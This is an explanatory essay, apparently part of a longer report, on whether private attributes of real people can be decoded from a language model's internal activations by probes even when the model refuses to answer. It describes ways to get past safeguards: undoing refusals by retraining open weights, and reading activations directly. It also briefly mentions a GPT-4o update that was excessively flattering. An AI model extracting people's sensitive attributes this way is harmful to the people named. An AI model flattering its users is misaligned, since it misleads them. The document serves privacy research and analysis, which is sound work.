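# Reading personal attributes of real people from a language model's internal activations

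## What it means to read a person's attributes from inside a model

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Some of that text is about particular people, such as news stories, obituaries, staff pages and old forum posts. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants usually train them to decline certain questions about named people, including questions about their religion, health or sexual orientation. A model that declines may still have learned the answer, and researchers have begun to look for such answers in the numbers a model computes while producing a reply.

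Hanne Oskarby, an invented example, is a hydrologist in a Danish town. Some years ago a local newsletter mentioned that she attends Quaker meetings, and a company later trained a chat model on text that included a copy of the page. When a user asks the model what religion Oskarby follows, it replies that it can't share that sort of personal information. The user learns almost nothing from this reply, because it would be the same if the model had learned the fact from the newsletter, had never seen her name in training, or had only an association between Danish names and the Lutheran church. What could someone learn about Oskarby by downloading the model and examining its internal activations?

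Refusals like this one follow written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, requires the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. Whether information is private depends partly on context. For example, the assistant should give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal one.

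### How a model handles a name

A model first cuts its input into tokens, chunks of text that are often only a few characters long, so a rare surname such as Oskarby probably becomes several. Each token gets a starting vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands, which then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer updates the vector in two steps. In slightly simplified notation, with *h* for the vector, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, write them as:

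*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next layer) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens in the passage. The MLP, a small neural network, processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it, so information that an early layer adds can remain many layers later. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

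In models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the prompt "Hanne Oskarby's religion is", the hidden state at the end of the surname therefore cannot depend on the word "religion", which comes later. If that state contains information about her religion, the model added it when processing her name, and it would be there whichever attribute the prompt mentioned next.

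The weights are the fixed numbers that define the starting vectors and the two steps. Training sets them once, whereas the model computes new hidden states for every input. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes weights as encoding the system's knowledge, which is fair, though they contain no separate entry for Oskarby. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the company's plain-language account of how it builds its models, stresses that the models do not store text like a database. If Oskarby's religion is in the model at all, it is spread over numbers that also serve many other purposes, and it shows up only when somebody runs the model on her name.

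In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model will continue the unfinished sentence about Oskarby's religion, truthfully or not, because nothing has taught it to decline. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, using prepared examples, human ratings and written principles, until the model follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. Refusal training, which is part of post-training, rewards the model for declining but does not directly reward it for losing the fact, and in that respect it looks more like discretion than forgetting. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) draws the same contrast for people, who remember the secrets they hear and protect them by judging what is appropriate to tell whom.

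### A chat window and a copy of the weights

Users of a chat service exchange text with a model through a provider, which can filter the text in both directions, watch for misuse, close accounts, and change the model when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to these safeguards once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can switch off the filters, which are separate programs, and retrain the model to undo its refusals. No one can monitor the users centrally or recall the copies. When testers found OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering after an update in April 2025, the company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this for gpt-oss-120b, which it released as open weights.

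Most of this concerns getting a model to produce text, but the more basic difference for Oskarby is white-box access, meaning that the downloader can inspect weights and hidden states as well as outputs. Without asking about religion, the downloader can run the model on a neutral sentence containing her name, save the hidden states, and apply a separate tool to them. One such tool is a probe, a small predictor trained on hidden states the model produces for people whose religion is already on record. Another is a relation operator, a linear map plus a constant that approximates the model's own computation from a subject to an answer. The output of either tool is called a readout. A refusal can't prevent the readout, because the model doesn't generate any text in the process.

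The OECD notes that openness comes in degrees, and a developer who publishes a model's weights may keep its training data private. Someone who downloads the model may then get a readout of "Quaker" for a person but be unable to search the training data for its source, such as a newsletter.

### Stored, inferred or guessed

A probe for religion returns a value for any name, even a newly invented one, so getting a value doesn't show where it came from. It could have at least three origins, with very different consequences for the person named.

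A *stored attribute* is a fact about a named person that the model learned from its training data. For example, the newsletter says that Oskarby is a Quaker, training on it changes the model's weights, and the readout for her name is then "Quaker". Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, writes such a fact as a triple of person, property and value, and counts it as personal data in the model if the model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it. A clean test would be to retrain the same model without the newsletter or any other mention of her religion and see whether the readout changes, but almost nobody can afford to do that for a large model.

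An *inferred attribute* is a property that a model works out from text a person wrote, without prior knowledge of that person. Suppose an anonymous forum post mentions an hour of silent worship and a clerk who writes the minutes. A model may represent the writer as a Quaker even though the post never uses the word. The evidence is in the post, and the model combines it with general knowledge of how Quakers worship. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) uses "inference" only for conclusions that the input does not state, and notes that some earlier privacy research also applied the term to extracting what a writer had stated openly.

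A *group guess* is a value suggested by a person's name, job or nationality rather than by anything else known about that person. For example, the readout for Oskarby is "Lutheran" because her name looks Danish and most Danes belong to the Lutheran church. This is wrong for her, and it would still be a guess for a neighbour who is Lutheran. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), a study of how models process first names, notes that the statistics of a name describe its bearers as a group and do not determine any one bearer's ethnicity or traits. To tell guesses from memory, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) has models classify American voters by race and includes people who first registered after the training data ended. Memorised voter records cannot explain a correct answer about these people, because their registrations cannot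 be in the training data.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since a model could store Oskarby's profession and guess her religion from it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), which argues that privacy research has concentrated too much on memorised text, sorts incidents partly by the role the model plays. Its "data-store" and "inference engine" roles match stored and inferred attributes fairly well, but a guess from a bare name fits neither role well. The closest match comes from *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which is about assistants that build profiles of their users. It sorts an assistant's claims about a user into grounded, reasonable, stereotyped and fabricated, and its invented users include some who fit a stereotype and some who contradict it.

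That last feature of the design matters for reading hidden states because if Oskarby were a Lutheran, a stored fact and a group guess would give the same readout, and the readout could not distinguish them. People who depart from their group's pattern are therefore the informative cases. Another approach is to compare the person's name with similar names. Staufer's scoring method subtracts part of the preference that the model shows for the same value when the sentence contains a similar name instead.

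An attribute that can be read from inside a model but is missing from its replies may be a guess based on the person's apparent group, rather than stored information about that person. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines this possibility for chat users by comparing what probes detect with the model's replies in conversations that contain only stereotyped hints about who the user is.

### The argument against releasing weights

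The worry about people like Oskarby can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Models store facts about particular people.
2. Those facts are present in the hidden state when the model processes the person's name.
3. Someone who does not know the answer can decode it from that state.
4. Refusal training leaves the facts in place.
5. The decoded answer is better than a guess and is not already easy to obtain.

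Therefore, releasing a model's weights exposes people despite its refusals.

All of these have to hold for the same person, the same attribute and the same model. Showing that a model stores the birthplaces of film stars and that a probe can read the nationality of footballers does not establish whether anyone can find out that a hydrologist is a Quaker.

Personal details can appear in a model's training data without leaving a recoverable trace in its weights, so even storage, which looks like the safest premise, is uncertain. Anthropic says that its training material incidentally contains names, contact information and biographical details, but a single mention in a newsletter may leave no trace. Developers often remove repeated copies of a passage before training, which makes the model less likely to reproduce it. The model might also retain Oskarby's profession from the page but not her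 religion. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for studying memorisation, advises treating different kinds of personal detail separately.

The premise about hidden states depends on where a fact sits, and there are two accounts of this. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, set them against each other. On the geometric account, which they develop, the vector for a name is roughly a sum of vectors for that person's attributes:

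*h*(Oskarby) ≈ *v*(religion: Quaker) + *v*(job: hydrologist) + *v*(birthplace: …) + …

On the newer account, the hidden state at a person's name already contains attributes such as religion, and later steps select the one needed to answer the question. If real models work this way, anyone with the right tool could read the person's religion from that state, even when the sentence is about rainfall. On the older account, the vector for a name is closer to an arbitrary label, and the weights act as a lookup table that returns "Quaker" only once the name is combined with the relation "religion of". The state at the surname might then contain nothing about religion. Someone who has downloaded the model could instead read the states after the question, but the model is also computing its refusal in those states. The name alone may also be too little to retrieve the fact, either because several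 people share it or because the model needs other details.

Decoding may fail even where the fact is present. A probe is trained on examples with known answers and then has to work on a person whose answer is unknown to whoever is using it. It can learn any pattern that predicts the training answers, and associations between names and religions predict them quite well. A probe may therefore score well on a list of known people while only guessing from group membership. Shrivastava and Holtzman train their probes to predict what the model says after its refusals are bypassed, and they do not claim that those replies are true. Such a probe can at best reveal what the model would have answered, and the model may be wrong about Oskarby.

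According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training, and post-training mostly changes its style. Shrivastava and Holtzman take this hypothesis from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues. If it is right, the fact remains in the model after refusal training. It could be wrong for facts like this one, because post-training adjusts the same weights that hold the knowledge, and some developers also try to delete facts deliberately. Whether the fact remains may matter less where the developer has also published the base model, because the downloader can read that model instead, and it has had no refusal training.

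The final premise requires that a readout do better than guessing from what is common in the population, and that the fact be hard to get in some other way. In a country where most people are Lutheran, someone who answers "Lutheran" every time will be right about most people without opening a model. A readout has to beat that, and to do so for the minority, who usually have more to lose. As for the second requirement, if the newsletter is still online, a search will find it. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines AI agents that gather scattered public traces into profiles, and Mireshghallah and Li treat this as a separate kind of incident, with the model as a search engine. OpenAI's rules require the assistant to refuse even when the information is online, but allow it to rework restricted text that a user has pasted in, because the user already has it and the added risk is small. The reasoning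 behind the second rule seems more relevant to published weights, except for pages that have since disappeared, because a copy of the weights outlasts them.

The premises about storage and availability are also hard to satisfy together. A fact that appears on a hundred web pages is more likely to be stored in the weights, but anyone can find it in a minute. The model is much less likely to have retained a fact that appeared once, on a page long since taken down, which is the kind of fact that would do real harm if exposed. For Oskarby, the argument holds only if the weights retained something from the newsletter and the downloader could not simply have looked it up.

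## What models store about particular people

Whether a language model stores facts about particular people depends partly on what counts as storing. Suppose a newsletter printed the sentence "Hanne Oskarby, a regular at the Quaker meeting, explained the new flood maps." A model has memorised the sentence verbatim if it can reproduce the exact words. It has learned the fact if it can answer a differently worded question about which religious group she belongs to. Either can happen without the other. A model might complete the sentence from its opening words but fail to answer any other question about her religion, or it might learn the fact from several pages without being able to quote any of them.

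### Reciting a passage

Researchers have mostly studied recitation, because it is easier to check. To test for discoverable memorisation, they split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix and give the model the prefix. The passage counts as memorised if the model outputs exactly the suffix. Extractable memorisation is harder to show, because someone without the training data has to find a prompt that makes the model produce the passage. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) defines both and notes that researchers treat the discoverable amount as an upper limit on what an outsider could extract. Extraction is closer to the privacy threat, since anyone who has the first half of the newsletter's sentence probably has the second half too.

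In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages from its training data that included people's contact details, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts. They also proposed a way to express how rare a memorised string is, which *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) adopts. A string *s* is *k*-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* examples of the training set *X*:

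|{*x* ∈ *X* : *s* ⊂ *x*}| ≤ *k*

Low values of *k* are worrying because a name next to a phone number in a single document exposes someone, while a common word does not. If the company trained on one copy of the newsletter, the sentence about Oskarby has *k* = 1.

Tests that used real training prefixes found far more memorised text than outsiders' attacks did. Nasr and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), suggested that real prefixes might draw out more text, or that the attacks may have recovered text that nobody could confirm without the training data. They tested open models with public training sets and found that existing attacks recovered much more than earlier studies had reported. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still treats the results of the two methods as only loose upper and lower bounds, respectively, on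 what a model has memorised.

Even the more generous test can miss a memorized passage, because it usually runs once and takes the most likely token at every step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) instead measures the probability that the passage appears at least once in *n* attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, that probability is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so a passage that appears in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred.

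In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from web text and prompted models with the words that originally preceded each one. Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), completed 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%. Memorisation also rose with the amount of training. These are rates of discoverable memorisation, measured by prompting with the original text, so they show that the strings are in the weights but not that someone without that text could extract them.

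Mireshghallah and Li argue that verbatim recall of pre-training data poses no significant privacy risk, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, because developers train on huge, varied collections and pass over them only a few times. They may well be right about verbatim recall, but a model might still store a fact about someone without being able to reproduce its source. Few of the older studies could test this. Lukas and colleagues (2023), for example, studied leaks of personal information after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller collection), where memorisation behaves differently.

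### Biographies planted in the training data

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) summarises earlier work as linking memorisation to prompt length, model size and the number of copies of a passage in the training data. These influences are hard to separate in ordinary web data, since a sentence that appears often may also be easy to predict. *Hubble* avoids this problem by deliberately inserting the text into the training data.

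Researchers trained pairs of models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair also saw biographies of invented people, such as Dora Sloan from Phoenix, Arizona. Each biography gave the person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and ID number. The researchers randomly chose whether each biography would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching passages from the rest of the data. So if the model recalls more about people whose biographies appeared 64 times than about those whose biographies appeared once, the extra copies explain the difference.

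Sixteen copies of a biography were enough for the larger model, trained on 100 billion tokens, to pick the right detail from a short list almost every time when the prompt included the surrounding text. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name, and lower still when the model had to write the detail out instead of choosing it. Somebody who already knows Oskarby's town and profession is therefore more likely to get her other details from the model than somebody who has only her name.

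The team also checked whether a biography leaves a statistical trace by testing how well one can tell biographies the model has seen from those it has not, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best of four tests scored 0.57 for biographies that appeared once, 0.69 for four copies, 0.90 for sixteen and 1.0 for sixty-four. A single mention therefore leaves very little trace, though perhaps some. When the team planted factual questions with their answers, one copy of each raised average accuracy on those questions in the models trained on 100 billion tokens.

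Training can also leave a trace of a passage without making the model more likely to recite it. The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens gave planted Wikipedia passages that appeared four times a measurably higher probability than unseen text, but recited them no more often. Recitation increased only at sixteen copies. Someone who has downloaded the weights can measure such probabilities directly.

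How much a model retains also depends on its size, the amount of training data and when the text appears in training. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion, and larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones. In another experiment, with 1-billion-parameter models, biographies inserted only during the first quarter of training had left no measurable memory by the end, while those inserted only during the last quarter were easier to recover than biographies spread over the whole run. At least for models of this size, this result conflicts with Mireshghallah and Li's suggestion that models memorise less late in training because they have become better at generalising. The late biographies were probably easier to recover because the models had less time to forget them.

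The models recalled some details better than others. At high repetition, they could identify most attributes almost perfectly from a name and nationality, but they chose the right occupation less than half the time. Email addresses were easy to recover in every format. The models could complete an ID number when given the whole biography before it, but they could not do so from the name alone and tended to write a general remark instead. The team therefore describes its results as lower bounds. None of the synthetic biographies includes a religion, so the results don't directly measure the attribute at issue for Oskarby.

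Models have even more trouble learning an attribute from text that only implies it. The team planted chat logs in which each user wrote in character, for instance as a dancer who dislikes country music, but left out the character descriptions. Given a username, the models did little better than chance at choosing the right description from ten. Given a description, they picked the right username at most 34% of the time. A model is more likely to learn that Oskarby is a Quaker from a newsletter that says so than from one that only lists Oskarby among the people at a silent meeting.

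The clearest evidence that models store facts as well as exact wording comes from biographies that the team reworded for every copy. A model trained on these could answer questions about the people in them. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded copies did better from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Models seem to link a fact to a person more flexibly when they see it worded in different ways than when they see one sentence repeated, so removing duplicate passages may not be enough to stop them from storing personal facts.

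### An audit of what models associate with names

The people in those biographies do not exist. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested what eight models produce about real people, using 50 features that range from eye colour and native language to medical conditions and criminal convictions. Five were commercial models accessed through a provider: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A. The other three, Qwen3 4B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B Instruct, have open weights.

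If Oskarby used their tool, she would enter her name and, for religion, the word "Quaker". The tool sends the model only the first two letters of her answer, as the cut-off last word of a sentence such as "Hanne Oskarby's religion is qu", and asks it to restore the word. It repeats this with differently worded sentences and with 20 random two-letter fragments in place of the true one. It then ranks the returned words, mostly by how often they occur, after adjusting for what the model returns when "Person" replaces Oskarby's name. A separate confidence score measures how far the answers converge on one value.

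As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on 100 public figures for each feature and on 100 invented names. They made the invented names by recombining real first names and surnames, then used web searches to screen out any that resembled real ones. In most models, confidence was clearly higher for the public figures, but confident answers could still be wrong, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number. On a combined score for accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1, Grok-3 reached 0.54 for public figures and GPT-5 reached 0.47, while the three open models averaged 0.22.

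According to the audit's summary, the commercial models reproduce public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation with precision often above 0.8, meaning that more than 80% of the values they select are right. In the detailed results, however, precision for religion was only 0.62 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.83 for party membership and 0.78 to 0.89 for sexual orientation. For medical conditions it was 0.29 to 0.52.

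The researchers then studied 458 ordinary residents of the European Union. The first 155 answered a survey and were most concerned about a model producing their phone number, home address or medical condition. The other 303 used the tool, each choosing three features to test on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's top answer was correct in 45% of cases, and its accuracy was at least 60% on 11 features, shown in the first 11 rows below. The last column gives the share of participants who had seen the information online or put it there.

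| Feature | People who chose it | Top answer correct | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% | 50% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% | 73% |
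| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Religion or worldview | 32 | 42% | 18% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |

The audit's headline figure of 11 features includes "number of people killed", which is zero for almost everyone, and "awards received", which three people tested. Excluding features that fewer than ten people chose leaves nine.

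Participants thought 87% of the outputs did not violate their privacy, but 72% of participants still wanted models to erase or correct personal data about them. They had mostly chosen harmless features to test. Fewer than 3% picked their phone number or a medical condition, so the study provides very little evidence about the information that worried people most.

### How much of it is guessing

GPT-4o was correct about 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% of the time for people who thought it did not. One would expect this gap if many of the correct answers were guesses based on that background. Accuracy was similar for rare names (46%) and common ones (50%), although a rare name should help if the model is recalling a particular person.

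Staufer and Morehouse accept that guessing plays a part but doubt that it explains everything. One of their reasons is that GPT-4o did well on minority values, such as blue eyes, where a model that always answered "brown" would fail. But the tool supplies the first two letters of the true answer, and in a sentence about eye colour, "bl" leads to "blue" and "br" to "brown", whoever the sentence is about. The random fragments can't offset this, because each contains at least one vowel, so none can be "bl" or "br". Comparing the results with those for "Person" should remove some of the advantage, but how much is unclear. In a check on public figures with Llama 3.1 8B, adding the 20 random fragments changed the share of probes counted as memorised only from 53.0% to 53.5%. The researchers take this to mean that the method is stable, but it could equally mean that the random fragments rarely produce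 a plausible alternative to the true answer.

The model was right about 61% of the features that people had seen or put online and 32% of the others. But people tend to put easily guessed features online, especially gender. Occupation is a better test of whether the model stored the information or guessed it, because occupation is often online and hard to guess from a name. Of the people who tested occupation, 83% said the information was online, but GPT-4o got it right for only 7%, even with the first two letters as a hint.

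Comparing public figures with ordinary participants gives a rough idea of which attributes depend on stored facts. Fame helped only moderately with gender, for which GPT-4o's precision was 0.99 for public figures, against 94% correct for participants, and with native language (0.92 against 77%). The gap was much larger for date of birth (0.83 against 4%) and occupation (0.61 against 7%). The comparison isn't exact, since participants judged their own results and the researchers used an automatic matching rule for the public figures. Even so, gaps that large are hard to explain unless the model has stored facts about the famous people and mostly lacks them for the others.

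Place of education is the most likely exception among the 11, since a name gives little indication of where somebody studied. But only ten people tested it, and the method tends to shorten long answers to a single word, so "un" could produce just "University", which a participant might accept. About half of the participants lived in Portugal, Poland or Italy, where "Catholic" is the obvious guess for religion, so an accuracy of 42% is weak evidence that GPT-4o had stored anything about the individuals.

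GPT-4o's confidence for participants fell between its confidence for public figures and for invented names. It may have stored something about some participants, but the invented names also contained fewer clues to guess from. The researchers had deliberately paired first names and surnames of different origins so that the combinations would be unlikely to exist, whereas a name like Oskarby's is consistently Danish. A better control would use invented names that are as typical of a country as the participants' own.

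The choice of method can also change the results a great deal. The researchers compared their tool with Staufer's earlier scoring method on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same public figures. For sex or gender, 5.6% of probes counted as memorised under the earlier method and 53.9% under the new one. For place of birth, the figures were 77.0% under the earlier method and 41.9% under the new one. Small changes in wording also mattered. For example, a model might restore a town correctly after "birthplace" but not after "birth location".

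In a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) concede that the output alone can't show whether the model stored, inferred or guessed a correct answer. The model may also have combined scattered details that together identify the person. Some readers of their work had taken a correct answer as proof of memorisation, and Staufer and colleagues list this among the misunderstandings such audits should guard against. They also note that attributes change and that people share names. Adding a town to the prompt may help single out the right person, but may also push the model towards a stereotype about people from that town.

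### From celebrities to people with no web presence

There is good evidence that models store facts about celebrities. Models give celebrities' birth dates and occupations far more reliably than those of ordinary people. Even small models that anyone can download do this. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached a precision of 0.90 on public figures' dates of birth. However, most of these facts can be found with a quick search.

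A model stores nothing about a person who appears nowhere in its training data, but it can still infer some attributes from the person's name. The *Hubble* models that were not trained on the planted biographies, when given only the name of one of the invented people, produced the right nationality well above chance. This happened because the team had chosen names to suit nationalities, and the models had learned the same pattern from ordinary web text. Any sensitive attribute that a tool returns for such a person is a guess based on group patterns, however confident it looks.

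The evidence is thinnest for people with a few dozen mentions, who probably have the most to lose. The audit's participants must have included some of these people, but nobody counted how often each participant appeared on the web. The closest evidence comes from the invented people with 16 or 64 biographies each. Taken at face value, it is alarming, because 16 were enough for near-perfect recall when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography.

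However, those 16 copies were in a training set of 100 billion tokens. *Hubble* notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many. If only relative frequency mattered, the same effect would take about 2,400 copies. That is surely too many, because larger models need fewer copies and *Hubble* tested none above 8 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect of more training data and more parameters in a model the size of gpt-oss-120b.

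Each invented biography also repeated all of a person's details, whereas a few dozen real pages about someone will mostly mention different things. Oskarby might appear in thirty reports on groundwater and only one newsletter that mentions her religion, so a model trained on them could learn her profession thoroughly but see her religion just once. For religion, the fact that matters here, she is closer to the invented people with a single biography, whom the best test could barely tell apart from people the model had never seen.

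## Probes: predicting an attribute from the hidden state for a name

Suppose that a model did retain from the newsletter that Hanne Oskarby is a Quaker. Someone who has downloaded the weights could find this fact only if the hidden state for her name contains it and they can decode it without already knowing her religion. A probe tests both conditions at once, so if it fails, either the state lacks the fact or the probe couldn't find it. Even a successful probe may have found something other than the fact.

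### How a name picks up facts

The starting vector for the last token of "Oskarby" represents only that token, which may be just "by", a common ending in Scandinavian names. Attention then adds information from the earlier tokens in the name. According to *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), the states for different people and places are easiest to tell apart about a fifth of the way through a model, at layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in Meta's Llama-2 7B.

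In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the layers of two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, add to the hidden state for a name. For each model they collected about 1,200 unfinished factual sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". To see what a hidden state contained, they applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to states from earlier layers and listed the 50 most probable tokens. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's list included "piano", "composition" and "violin".

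They then counted how many of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly half. The average of the name's starting vectors gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the content came from later processing. The researchers switched off parts of that processing and found that the MLP steps in the early layers were the main source.

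The model predicts the answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about the subject has to reach that token. Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to other parts of the sentence, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the name cut it by up to 60%, but only in later layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token first, after which the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the state at the name. In about 70% of cases, this extraction happened in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step.

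If this mechanism also works for Oskarby, the hidden state at her surname already encodes her religion. But the experiment covered only facts that the models could already state about subjects that Wikipedia describes.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe a name's vector as a sum of attribute vectors. They prove that a one-layer model can store *R* facts about each of *N* people in name vectors whose length grows only as *R* log *N*, so doubling the number of people lengthens each vector by a fixed amount. When they trained small models on random facts, vectors of 128 numbers were enough to store 16 facts for each of 4,096 names. With much shorter vectors, about 80% of the wrong answers were other facts about the same subject. A lack of room in the vector is therefore unlikely to protect Oskarby, although in a real model the weights still have to produce that vector from the pieces of her name.

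To check how these small models found an answer, the researchers froze a trained network, made up new facts, and built name vectors that encoded them. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it had evidently learned to select a fact from the name's vector rather than store each fact in its weights. For large pretrained models, the researchers have only the weaker evidence that probes can read the facts.

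### Training on known people and reading strangers

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Each hidden state in Llama-2 7B contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one attribute has 4,096 weights, usually plus a constant. Researchers choose the weights using examples of people whose attribute is already known.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through a model and saved the hidden state at its last token, separately for every layer. Write *A* for the resulting table, with one row per person and one column per number in the state, *Y* for the known years of death, and *W* for the weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

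‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

and the solution is

*Ŵ* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term in the sum is the total squared error on the known people. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without a penalty, a probe with more weights than training examples can usually match any set of labels exactly, even random ones, and then do badly on everyone else. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out training examples and checking how well the remaining ones predicted them.

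The predicted year for a new name with hidden state *h* is *hŴ*. A probe for a yes-or-no attribute, such as being a Quaker, works in much the same way. The training labels are 1 for Quakers and 0 for others, and the user flags names whose predicted value is above a chosen threshold.

To predict Oskarby's religion, someone could train the probe on politicians, clergy and celebrities. That would work only if the model represents religion the same way for a small-town hydrologist as for a bishop. The user can't check the probe's accuracy on strangers, because that requires already knowing their religion.

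### Memorised, but not readable at the name

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested when a fact can be read from the hidden state at a person's name. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, drawn at random. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of these people. The names carried no information about the attributes, so guessing from the group a name suggests can't be more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and any higher accuracy has to come from the biographies.

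In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the six facts always in the same order. The models memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But a probe applied after the name, just before the first fact, identified the employer for only about 2% of people, while always guessing the most common employer would have been right for 1.5%. The probe's accuracy stayed at that level through the birth date, birth city and university, then jumped to nearly 100% at the token just before the employer. The model had linked the employer to all the text before it rather than to the person's name. Probing only the name would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model had not stored the employer.

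The result reversed when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. The probe could then read all six attributes with close to 100% accuracy before the text had mentioned any of them. Allen-Zhu and Li also taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% with one biography per person and 96.6% with five varied ones. Even without rewording, five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%, compared with 4.4% for a single shuffled copy. Another probe, given only the full name, succeeded and failed in much the same cases as the question answering.

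This fits the finding in *Hubble* that models learned facts more flexibly from reworded biographies, and it suggests that a fact from a single newsletter would be hard to read at Oskarby's name. But varied texts about other people may make it easier. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and left the texts about the original people unchanged. Question-answering accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text instead of biographies didn't have this effect. The models apparently learned from the people with varied biographies to store such facts with the name, and then did the same for everyone else. Real training data covers many celebrities, so the lack of variety may not protect a person with only one page.

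But even with one biography per person, the models in the basic runs went through the whole set of biographies at least 540 times. A company training a large model might process the newsletter about Oskarby once or a few times. The experiments show that a fact can become readable from the hidden state for a name even if the model has seen it in only one wording, but not that a model would learn it from a single exposure. The *Hubble* models retained almost nothing from biographies that appeared once.

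### Historical figures, legislators and other public people

For historical figures, the probe's predictions were fairly accurate. Accuracy is usually measured with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On people not used to train the probe, Gurnee and Tegmark reached an *R*² of 0.785 with Llama-2 7B, 0.804 with 13B and 0.835 with 70B. Using a small neural network as a more flexible probe improved accuracy very little. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Putting a question about the fact before the name made little difference, as one would expect if the model adds such facts to a name whatever the prompt is about. However, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

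A probe with an *R*² of 0.785 can still be imprecise. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis and found that half of the predictions from Llama-2 7B were off by more than 95 years. The dates span nearly 2,800 years, and almost all of the variation lies between centuries, so a probe can score well by putting people in the right century. Among people from the same century, the predicted order was almost unrelated to the true one, with a correlation of at most 0.12. This is only mildly reassuring for religion, because the sensitive information is itself a broad category.

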